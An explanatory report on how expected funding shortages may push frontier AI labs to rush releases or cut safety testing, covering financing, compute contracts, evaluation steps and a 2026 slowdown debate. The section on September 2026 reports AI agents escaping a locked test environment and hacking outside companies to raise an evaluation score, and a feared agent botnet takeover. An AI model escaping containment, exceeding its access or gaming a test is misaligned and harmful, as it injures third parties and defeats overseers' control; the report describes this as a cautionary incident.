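# How expected funding downturns affect frontier AI labs' release timing and safety spending

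## How frontier labs are funded and how models are tested before release

Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of their history, the independent labs have spent more than their customers paid them, and investors, cloud companies and lenders have covered the difference. Other labs rely on a corporate parent. The amount of funding available varies over time, and a lab that expects a shortage may release a model sooner, give testers less time with it, or cut safety spending well before it has trouble paying its bills.

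People who follow the industry disagree about whether labs change their release timing or safety spending when they expect funding to fall. Some expect labs to rush releases when money is scarce. Others expect development to slow across the industry because every lab can afford less. A third group thinks labs watch their rivals far more closely than their investors. Labs seldom explain their choice of release dates, so most of the argument rests on indirect evidence, which is hard to interpret without some understanding of how labs are funded and how models are tested.

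### Where the money comes from

Frontier labs raise their largest sums by selling shares. At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) closed a round at a valuation of $852 billion, with $122 billion in committed capital, which is money investors have promised but may not yet have paid. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that, more than a quarter of the whole round, depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. A payment like this is a tranche, a part of an investment that the investor pays only on a set date or once the company meets a condition.

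Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, so three companies accounted for $110 billion of the $122 billion, and two of them sell OpenAI the chips and cloud services it runs on. Suppliers often invest in AI companies that buy from them. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) describes big technology firms investing billions in AI start-ups that immediately spend the money on the investors' cloud services. An investor who gets part of the money back as sales is probably more patient than a venture fund. The arrangement also makes the lab dependent on the financial health of a few firms.

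Labs also borrow, though their partners take on much of the debt. OpenAI had not drawn on its credit line of about $4.7 billion as of March 2026. Its data-centre partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion on projects tied to it, according to a Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times, *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), in which a senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as using "other people's balance sheets". Some lenders accept the chips as collateral. S&P Global warns that such deals create large obligations that do not show up as ordinary debt, and that the chips could lose much of their value if demand for models slowed.

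Labs also fund themselves from revenue, which was trivial a few years ago but no longer is. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month by March 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier, and that its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash. A lab in that position can pay for some of its own growth, but it still needs outside funding if it has promised to grow faster than its customers do.

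A lab with a corporate parent faces different pressures. Google DeepMind draws on Alphabet's profits and does not have to raise money from venture investors. Elon Musk's xAI merged into the rocket company SpaceX, which spent $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital expenditure on AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Parents' funds are also limited. *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a June 2026 projection that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, these companies would have to borrow or draw down savings to keep building at the same rate.

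### Where it goes, and why labs promise it so early

Frontier labs spend most of their money on computing. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models for customers), and about $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures are approximate because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. Spending on computing has since shifted further towards research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, against $2.4 billion for serving customers. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft.

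None of these breakdowns lists safety spending separately. Safety spending means the staff, computing power and money that a lab devotes to evaluation, safeguards, alignment research (work on making models behave as their developers intend) and security. Labs differ in what they count as safety spending, and much of it is included in the research total, so outsiders cannot see whether it rises or falls.

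Labs promise this money long before they earn it because data centres take a long time and a lot of money to build. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, against only $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Builders want a customer under contract before they commit to that cost and begin construction. The lab therefore signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, and owes the money whether or not its revenue arrives. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, totalled $900.9 billion by November 2026, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

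In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the risk of ordering too much computing capacity, which takes a year or two to build or reserve. In his example, a lab's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and would reach $1 trillion if the trend held. If the lab ordered $1 trillion of computing on that assumption and then took in $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Being wrong by one year about when demand arrives is enough to bankrupt it. So the lab orders less than it hopes to need and accepts that it may have to turn customers away.

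Amodei also gave a stylised model of a lab's budget, in which the lab pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of the computing serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and half trains new models, which leaves $50 billion in profit. The lab fixes the total in advance, but demand determines the split. If demand is lower than expected, more computing is left for research but the lab loses money. If demand is higher, profits rise but research gets less computing. Testing presumably draws on the research half. In that case, a lab with weak sales could have plenty of computing for testing but too little money to pay testers.

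Amodei said a lab could not put everything into research and ignore customers, because without revenue it could not raise money or sign computing deals for the following year. Released products therefore help a lab persuade people to fund its next model, which makes it at least plausible that worries about funding could affect the release schedule.

### How a funding window closes

A funding window is a period in which investors will supply large sums on terms a lab accepts. Nobody knows in advance when it will close, so economists describe this kind of risk with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate were 5 per cent a month, an invented figure, the chance that the window was still open after six months would be 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Two extra months of testing would carry roughly a one-in-ten chance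 that the window closed during the delay.

Investors usually offer worse terms before they stop investing altogether. They may offer a lower valuation, so the lab has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. If the share price falls below that of the previous sale, the deal is called a down round. Companies dread down rounds because they reduce the value of the shares used to pay staff and make the company look weak. Investors may instead accept the price but offer less money.

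OpenAI ran into both problems in late 2026 without reaching a down round. Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company cut both the amount it was seeking and its target valuation because too few investors were interested. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the new target valuation at $1.25 trillion, still well above the $852 billion valuation in March.

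Debt can also become more expensive. By November 2026, the US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates once that year, and another increase was under discussion for December (Garfinkle, 2026, *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*). When a lab's partners have borrowed the money, higher rates affect the lab indirectly, as when a site opens late or a supplier demands better terms.

Companies can also lose access to the public stock market. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States files an S-1, a registration document, with the securities regulator, and it cannot sell any until the registration takes effect. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it said the offering would "depend on market conditions and other factors". The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October,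 nearly five months later, and markets can change a lot in that time. A company can postpone its listing, as OpenAI did when it moved its expected listing into the first half of 2027, but any funding tranche that depends on the listing is then delayed too.

One lab can still have access to funding while another is losing it. Emily Zheng, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Garfinkle that the market for public offerings remained closed to all but a select few companies, such as SpaceX and Anthropic. In August, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic as a case study in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. By December, OpenAI was struggling to fill a funding round. Any claim that a downturn changed labs' behaviour therefore needs evidence of which labs had reason to expect one.

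The fear behind such expectations is reasonable. S&P Global reviewed 14 generative AI front-runners from early 2024 and found that nine had stalled and fallen behind by early 2026. Of the ten best-funded, three had gone bankrupt, lost most of their substance, or had their staff hired away by a larger company.

### From a finished training run to a release

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before the lab offers it to users. Testing time is how many days or weeks evaluators have with a near-final version. Results from an earlier version may not apply to the released model, because labs keep adjusting a model after the main training run.

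The lab's own staff first test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how much AI research it could do unaided. They also look for deception, sabotage and cheating on tasks. Automated question sets take hours or days. Other methods take weeks, such as having specialists probe the model by hand or running trials that compare people with and without the model's help. Good evaluators also spend time on elicitation, which means giving the model tools, better instructions or extra training to find out the most it can do. Outsiders can't easily tell when elicitation was rushed, because a model whose abilities were missed gets the same test results as one that lacks them.

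Outside testers usually come next, including non-profit evaluators such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The lab decides when they get access and to which version, so they can easily lose testing time if the near-final model is late and the launch date doesn't move. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic planned to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would mean they didn't have to wait for the lab to hand over a model.

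Meanwhile, engineers train the model to refuse certain requests, build filters that screen its inputs and outputs, set up account monitoring, and secure the model against theft. Testers then attack these safeguards to see whether they hold. Finally, the lab decides whether to approve the release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Most labs also publish a report on the tests, often called a system card.

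A lab in a hurry can do less of a pre-release step, overlap it with other work, or postpone it until after launch. Some steps are much easier to cut back or reschedule than others.

| Step | Shorten it | Run it in parallel | Move it after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated internal tests | Little to gain | Easily, on earlier versions | Possible, but saves almost nothing |
| Expert probing and human trials | Easily, with fewer people and attempts | Yes, if results carry over to the final version | Possible, and users bear the risk meanwhile |
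| Outside testing | Easily, since the lab controls access | Yes, with early or embedded access | Possible |
| Building and attacking safeguards | Hard to build faster, easy to attack less | Yes, during training | Only if the lab restricts the model at first |
| Sign-off | Easily | No, it needs the results | No |
| Published report | Easily | Yes, for most of the text | Easily |

Overlapping training and testing is often good management. A lab that starts its slow tests on an early version of a model and repeats the fast ones on the final version may lose very little. A short gap between the end of training and release therefore does not prove that testing was poor, though it is a bad sign if there is no evidence of earlier testing. Public release is also an imperfect deadline for testing, because a lab's own staff may use a model for weeks beforehand, and some of the risks that worry evaluators,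 such as sabotage of the lab's own research, begin with that internal use.

Firms spend money on research computing for a model several months before its public release, as Epoch AI notes in its work on development costs. By the time evaluators receive a near-final version, most of the money has been spent and the model has earned nothing from customers. Each further week of testing postpones that revenue. This is also true in a boom, but a lab that doubts it can raise more money has a stronger reason to avoid delay.

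### Earlier contractions in AI funding

Funding for AI has fallen sharply before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government withdrew support from most university AI research. DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut back in the same period. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules) and the specialised computers that ran them. In 1987 cheaper workstations destroyed the market for those computers. Customers also found expert systems costly to maintain, and DARPA cut its spending again. The next contraction had little to do with AI and came when internet shares collapsed and American venture investment fell by roughly four-fifths between 2000 and 2002.

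These episodes show that AI funding can disappear quickly. They offer almost no evidence about how a downturn affects safety testing, because nobody ran safety tests at the time. The systems of the period could not help anyone build a weapon, government agencies paid for much of the work, and no small group of companies was racing to release rival models to the public.

The 2022 downturn is a closer precedent. Central banks raised interest rates, technology shares fell by about a third and venture investors pulled back. Anthropic had raised $580 million that April in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and funding for frontier labs quickly recovered. Elsewhere the downturn lasted longer. Zheng's figures show that, apart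 from a few giant listings, the amount venture investors recover by selling their stakes has stayed low every year since the pandemic. A general venture downturn can evidently have little effect on frontier labs. Labs were only beginning to test systematically for dangerous abilities in 2022, so there is no earlier level of testing against which to measure a cut.

### One question or several?

The worry about downturns and safety combines three claims that could be true or false separately. An expected downturn may not change release dates, since a lab might court investors harder or bring forward a share sale instead. If dates do change, testing may not suffer, since the lab could start testing earlier or drop a product feature. Scarce money could cut safety budgets even if every release date stays the same, for example if a lab stops hiring evaluators while it goes on paying for the computing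 it has promised to buy.

Funding could affect these decisions in at least three ways. The deadline effect is the pressure to release earlier because money may be unavailable later. The prize effect is the change in how much labs rush when a downturn lowers the expected gain from winning the race. The budget effect is the change in what a lab can do, including training and testing, when it has less to spend. These effects can work in opposite directions. For example, a lab might rush to release a model it has already paid for, then take longer over the next one because it can no longer afford to train it quickly.

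## The view that a closing funding window rushes releases

People who expect scarce money to rush releases start from the gap between what a lab has promised to pay and what it can count on earning. In an April PitchBook analyst note titled *OpenAI*, Rolfes (2026) put the company's infrastructure obligations at more than $1.15 trillion and its revenue at roughly $2 billion a month. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI projects in net revenue for that year. Rolfes wrote that revenue can fall, but the obligations are "multiyear commitments that do not flex downward."

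A lab with large bills has to keep raising money, and releasing a new model helps. A new model brings in customers, and investors are mostly paying for growth. It also supports the lab's claim to be at the frontier, which is hard to make with a model that rivals overtook months ago. So a lab that expects investors to pull back in the spring has a reason to release in the winter, even if its testers want more time.

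Rolfes's note contains some evidence that products and funding are linked in this way. OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and business sales. Rolfes then moved his estimate of when OpenAI could realistically list its shares from the last quarter of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027. In his judgement, weak sales had delayed the company's access to public investors by at least half a year. A better model released sooner might have kept those customers, though that is an inference.

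Valuation also matters, though less than getting the money at all. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and in the autumn it was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To raise $20 billion, it would have to sell about 2.35 per cent of the company at the lower valuation, but 1.6 per cent at the higher one. The difference is worth a little over $6 billion, or about three months of OpenAI's revenue as of March. If a well-received model could move investors even part of the way towards the higher valuation, delaying its release for a few extra weeks of testing would look expensive.

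A lab doesn't always need a public release to attract investment. It can show an unreleased model privately to a venture fund or a cloud company. That is much harder to do with the many investors in a public offering, so the argument that a closing funding window rushes releases is stronger when a lab is preparing to go public.

### The rush to list shares

In January, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) described OpenAI as reportedly racing to list its shares before Anthropic, in the last quarter of the year. Anthropic submitted its draft registration first, on 1 June. Three days later, the writer Alberto Romero suggested in *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time* that the labs' race "was never toward AGI but against the clock". The labs had raised money partly on the promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people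 at most intellectual work, was close. Romero thought that story had "a fleeting shelf life", so the labs had to sell shares before investors stopped believing it.

Romero's evidence came from customers. Microsoft was cancelling licences for Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost, Uber had capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool, and Starbucks had retired an AI tool after nine months because it was unreliable. Romero did not accuse the labs of bad faith, and he said he did not share the harsher view of Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief strategist, that early investors were using the listings to pass their risk to the public. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University took a similar position to Romero's in Fortune (2026), describing the race to go public as a race to sell a story "before the ROI numbers catch up with it".

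Events since then do not fit this view well in Anthropic's case. Its revenue rose sharply, and it does not seem to have rushed to list. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted in June that the company could list by mid-August if it followed SpaceX's timetable, and called it one of the few that could go public in any market. Anthropic's public filing came in October, though the regulator's review explains some of the wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that growth had slowed in the third quarter, which gives Romero some support. He also found that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, enough to get through a bad year in the markets.

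According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026), analysts thought going public first could be decisive for Anthropic or OpenAI, because investors might not have the appetite for two big AI offerings at once. Rolfes's reason was that investors would use the first company's price to judge the next one. If Anthropic listed first, with smaller obligations and better margins, OpenAI would look worse by comparison. Axios thought the order hardly mattered, since Wall Street already knew both companies well.

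OpenAI postponed its listing into 2027, although it should have hurried after June if being first was worth so much. Someone who believes in the first-to-list advantage could plausibly answer that OpenAI's finances kept it from hurrying, and that its trouble filling a private round in the autumn is the sort of penalty Rolfes had in mind. But that would mean a lab under financial pressure may be unable to speed up what it most wants to bring forward, in this case its listing.

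Anthropic's October registration statement gave results for the six months to the end of June. A model released in August could impress investors in October, but its sales would not appear in those results. If a planned listing pushes labs to release models early, much of the pressure should therefore come two or three quarters before the shares go on sale.

### Reaching transformative AI before about 2030

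A longer-range version of the argument has the funding window closing around 2030. Epoch AI has estimated that by then a developer could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as for OpenAI's GPT-4. Electricity and chip production severely constrain runs much larger than that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument about money. By his rough estimate, the largest training run of 2020 cost $3 million to $5 million, and the cost of the largest run rose about 300-fold over the next five years. Another 300-fold rise would bring it to $500 billion in 2030, which he thinks even the big technology companies could not pay for. He expects progress to taper off if AI has not radically transformed the economy by then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, called this idea "this decade or bust" in his 2024 essay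 series *Situational Awareness*.

At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $19 billion a year on computing for research and future models. Kokotajlo's hypothetical $500 billion training run would cost more than 25 times as much.

Kokotajlo is forecasting progress, so applying his forecast to a lab's release schedule requires a further inference. A lab leader who accepted the forecast would think that computing can grow rapidly for only a few more years, and that each month of delay uses up some of that time. Since released models help pay for the next training run, delaying one release could also hold back the models after it.

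The effect on any single release should be small, though. About four years remain until the end of 2030, and two extra weeks of testing are about 1 per cent of that. During those weeks the lab can keep training its next model and use the finished one in its own research. So a 2030 deadline is a better reason to hurry training than to shorten testing before a public release.

No lab leader appears to have publicly tied a release date to this belief. The closest evidence of labs acting on it is the size of their computing contracts, which is ambiguous. OpenAI's obligations are so large relative to its revenue that they look like a bet on very fast progress. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036, so it is hardly planning for everything to be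 settled by 2030. Amodei has also described holding back on computing orders for fear of bankruptcy. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. That is a reason to hurry, but it comes from competition and would remain even if investors were generous.

### Money with dates and conditions

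Investors sometimes turn a general worry about funding into a deadline, as SoftBank did with its 2025 investment in OpenAI. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI's for-profit arm restructured its investors' claims on its profits by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. OpenAI thus had about nine months to secure the other $20 billion. It reorganised in October, and SoftBank made its final payment on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

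That deadline mattered a great deal, but mainly to lawyers and negotiators. The terms SoftBank published include no condition about releasing a model.

SoftBank's next investment put even less pressure on OpenAI. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists three payments of $10 billion, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, at a valuation the companies had agreed in February. OpenAI had to meet only customary closing conditions. If investors had lost interest over the summer, SoftBank would still have owed the money at the February price. Tranches like these protect a lab against a closing funding window, so they should reduce the pressure to rush releases.

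Amazon's $35 billion commitment to OpenAI is harder to judge. Two days before the deal, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the money would depend on a public listing or an AGI milestone. Amazon (2026) then filed the commitment letter with the US securities regulator, with several important passages redacted. The letter allows Amazon to buy the shares at any time. Amazon must buy them if OpenAI gives notice of a listing, with at least four weeks to do so, or within five business days of learning of a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is redacted.

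GeekWire reported speculation that the hidden trigger was AGI, but it also cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". His remark doesn't rule out a trigger tied to a model, because he was talking about deals that end at AGI, and this clause would start a payment. Even if there is such a trigger, a technical milestone might require OpenAI only to build the model, not release it publicly. The commitment also runs until the end of 2028 unless something ends it sooner, so the expiry date puts little pressure on any launch in 2026.

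Anthropic's contracts contain the terms that come closest to a release condition. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, "tied to certain commercial milestones". By the end of June, $15 billion of that was still available. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion that depended on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the contracts Anthropic filed with its registration statement, Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity and Google's on revenue targets, but that Anthropic blacked out the figures.

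A successful new model is one of the surest ways to meet a revenue target. If Anthropic were falling just short of a target that billions of dollars depended on, it would have a reason to release sooner that outsiders could not see, even though the target sets no release date. This is the best support for the rushed-release view in any of the contracts. The incentive would exist in good markets as well as bad ones, but a lab that expected other investors to withdraw would need Google's money more.

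Other terms reduce the pressure. Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for Anthropic's chip rent. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. This borrowing is expensive, but it means Anthropic doesn't have to launch a model to pay the rent.

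### From an early release to shorter testing

A lab that brings a release forward to help it raise money doesn't have to test less, since it can overlap testing with training or release first to a few trusted customers. A lab about to seek billions of dollars also has more to lose than usual from an embarrassing model. Romero and Rolfes were arguing about share sales, and applying their argument to testing requires two further assumptions: that a lab with a motive to sell shares early will also release its model early, and that it will cut testing to do so.

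Defenders of this view can reply that testing comes near the end of development, so earlier delays can reduce the time left for it. A lab might plan 26 weeks of training and four weeks of testing, and tell investors when to expect the launch. If training overruns by two weeks, the lab must either miss the date or halve the testing. Outsiders are much more likely to notice a late launch than rushed testing. Defenders can also cite press reports of testers getting days for work that once took months.

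This reply makes a good case that fixed launch dates are bad for testing. But a lab might fix a date for many reasons besides funding, such as a rival's expected launch or a promise to a large customer. Holding investors responsible would require evidence that a lab tests for less time when it has reason to fear for its funding.

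## The view that scarce money slows the race

A lab that fears for its funding could also train fewer models, which would leave it with fewer releases to rush. Training is the biggest expense it could cut without losing sales straight away, because it would still earn revenue from its existing models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving customers.

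Scarce money could slow progress considerably. Kokotajlo's rough figures imply that the cost of the largest training run has slightly more than tripled each year. At that rate, spending on the largest run grows tenfold in about two years. If labs could raise it by only 50 per cent a year, a tenfold increase would take almost six years. Cheaper chips, better training methods and AI systems that do research would make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

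A downturn also makes winning less valuable. Part of the reward for having the best model is a higher valuation, and if investors are paying less for every AI company, a month's lead over rivals is worth less too. Some rich companies already seem willing to come second. Siegler (2026) noted in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said publicly that they were content to let others lead. That position is easier for them to take because both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

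A lab that can't afford a new model can still sell more of the old one, for example by making it cheaper to run or building products around it. *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, quoted Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund manager Global X, who thought the industry could move from spending on construction to making money from what it had already built. Sebastien Mallet, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, said in the same article that a world-changing technology doesn't guarantee an attractive return on every investment in it. Investors who share Mallet's view would rather see a lab profit from its current model than build a bigger one the following year.

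Labs contract for computing capacity in advance, which delays any slowdown from a funding downturn. Weak sales leave more of a lab's reserved capacity free for research, so it might train more in the first months. If it stopped signing new contracts in December 2026, the resulting shortage would slow it in 2028 or shortly before. It would slow down sooner only if it couldn't pay its existing bills or resold some of its capacity.

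### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, some labs slowed down for reasons with little obvious connection to money. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. By August, Siegler thought the frontier looked "sort of paused".

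The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in early September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which he argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

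Amodei gave two reasons, both about safety. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

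The essay set out three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Under this plan, labs would keep training models but take "adequate time to align and safeguard" them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei added proposals for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

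Rival leaders agreed within hours. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too.

Chip makers' shares fell sharply when markets opened on Monday 14 September. 李 reported falls of more than 6 per cent for SK Hynix and 4 per cent for Samsung Electronics, and of nearly 5 per cent for Micron before the New York market opened. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Markets, said investors had priced AI and chip shares on the assumption of both strong demand and rapid technical progress, so even a possible delay was enough to make them sell.

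The wider American market fell much less. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 0.48 per cent that day and the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.56 per cent. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 1.67 per cent, while communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79 per cent. Investors may have thought the big buyers of chips would spend less on them, but a single day's figures can't establish that.

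The slowdown calls were one of several possible explanations for the day's stock market losses. Oil closed above $105 a barrel, the 30-year Treasury yield reached 5.38 per cent, and traders saw an 88 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) credited a moderate easing in oil prices with trimming the losses late in the day and blamed the AI safety debate mainly for the fall in chip shares, an account that seems about right.

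If the calls did move chip share prices, the prospect of slower progress made investors less willing to fund AI, which is the reverse of scarce money slowing progress. Anyone who finds that releases slowed while funding was scarce will have to work out whether the slowdown or the scarcity came first.

### Would a slowdown help the labs' finances?

A coordinated slowdown could let labs earn money from each model for longer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model costs $3 billion to train and brings in $500 million a month after the cost of serving customers. If a rival's better model takes its customers after six months, the lab only breaks even. If all the labs agree to slow down and the model lasts nine months, the lab makes a $1.5 billion profit. A lab that slowed down alone would not get this benefit, because its rivals would replace its model just as quickly. Amodei made a similar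 point in his essay, writing that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The labs had a possible financial motive for calling for a slowdown. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, an article for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, described labs that must pay for successive research cycles while securing enough infrastructure for fast-growing demand. Hsiao wrote that a coordinated slowdown could give them "financial breathing room", but cautioned that public evidence does not establish cost pressure as the motive for the appeals.

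Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called AI companies' warnings self-serving in a post reported by Griffing (2026) in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*. He argued that language models are not AI, so there is nothing to slow down, and that slowing down helps incumbents while competition is "coming up fast". He also argued that companies about to sell shares need hype, that calling a product dangerously good is hype, and that the warnings provide cover for slowing growth as the listings look likely to be delayed.

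His first point was already untenable. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and its Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. His point about incumbents is better, since any agreed limit on progress would tend to protect whoever was ahead. But that would be true even if every lab leader were sincere, so it is little evidence of why they spoke.

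The charge about slowing growth fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI had missed revenue targets earlier in the year, and in its coverage of the slowdown calls, Xinhua reported that Altman had confirmed the delay of OpenAI's listing to 2027. Anthropic, whose chief executive started the episode, reportedly still planned to list that autumn. Its growth did slow in the third quarter, but it was not short of cash. It also had to publish its accounts before listing, and did so about six weeks after the essay, so it could not have hidden weak sales for long. A company about to sell shares also takes a risk by telling investors that its industry should slow down.

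The timing supports the safety explanation, because the breach came before the essay and OpenAI had already paused some training without waiting for its rivals. A short pause also saves little money when a lab has already committed to paying for the computing. A lab that wanted a slowdown mainly to cut costs would try to shrink its computing contracts, and Anthropic's were still very large in November.

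None of this rules out mixed motives. The one step Anthropic took alone, giving evaluators access, didn't require it to delay any release. Amodei left the costly part, limiting the rate of progress, to an agreement that would also bind rivals. A purely financial motive would explain that, but so would a sincere fear of losing to less careful competitors.

### Could a slower pace prolong the boom?

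Some investors thought a slowdown would be good for business. Leung said the executives' support for slower development would not directly change spending on chips, power and data centres, and might lengthen the development cycle. If sales kept growing while new capabilities arrived a little more slowly, companies would have time to earn back what they had spent.

Ma (2026) reported in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance could* that the market strategist Ed Yardeni, speaking in late October, thought the boom's financial, physical and political constraints were "healthy" for its durability. If capital flows less easily, companies have to choose their projects more carefully and are less likely to overbuild. Oxford Economics added that a slower build-out would ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. Lower rates would make it cheaper for the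 labs' partners to borrow.

If this view is right, a mild shortage of capital now makes a severe one later less likely. A lab that believed this would have less reason to rush out a model before it lost access to funding. But Yardeni also warned that shares could fall further if capital constraints got worse. Nobody knows in advance how much tightening is healthy.

It is also unclear how much the constraints were slowing anyone at the frontier. Yardeni expected the largest technology companies to keep their access to finance and go on spending. Ma gave projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would together invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Companies with weaker balance sheets were the ones that might have to pull back. They included the "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI computing, whose borrowing costs had soared.

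### Fewer models, but not necessarily more testing

Even if a downturn lengthens the time between models, each model may get no more testing. Suppose a lab has 60 testers and releases six models a year, so each release gets ten person-years of testing. If it cuts back to four releases and keeps all its testers, each release gets 15. If it also lays off half the testers, each gets 7.5, which is less than before the slowdown. A lab short of money has a reason to cut both releases and testers.

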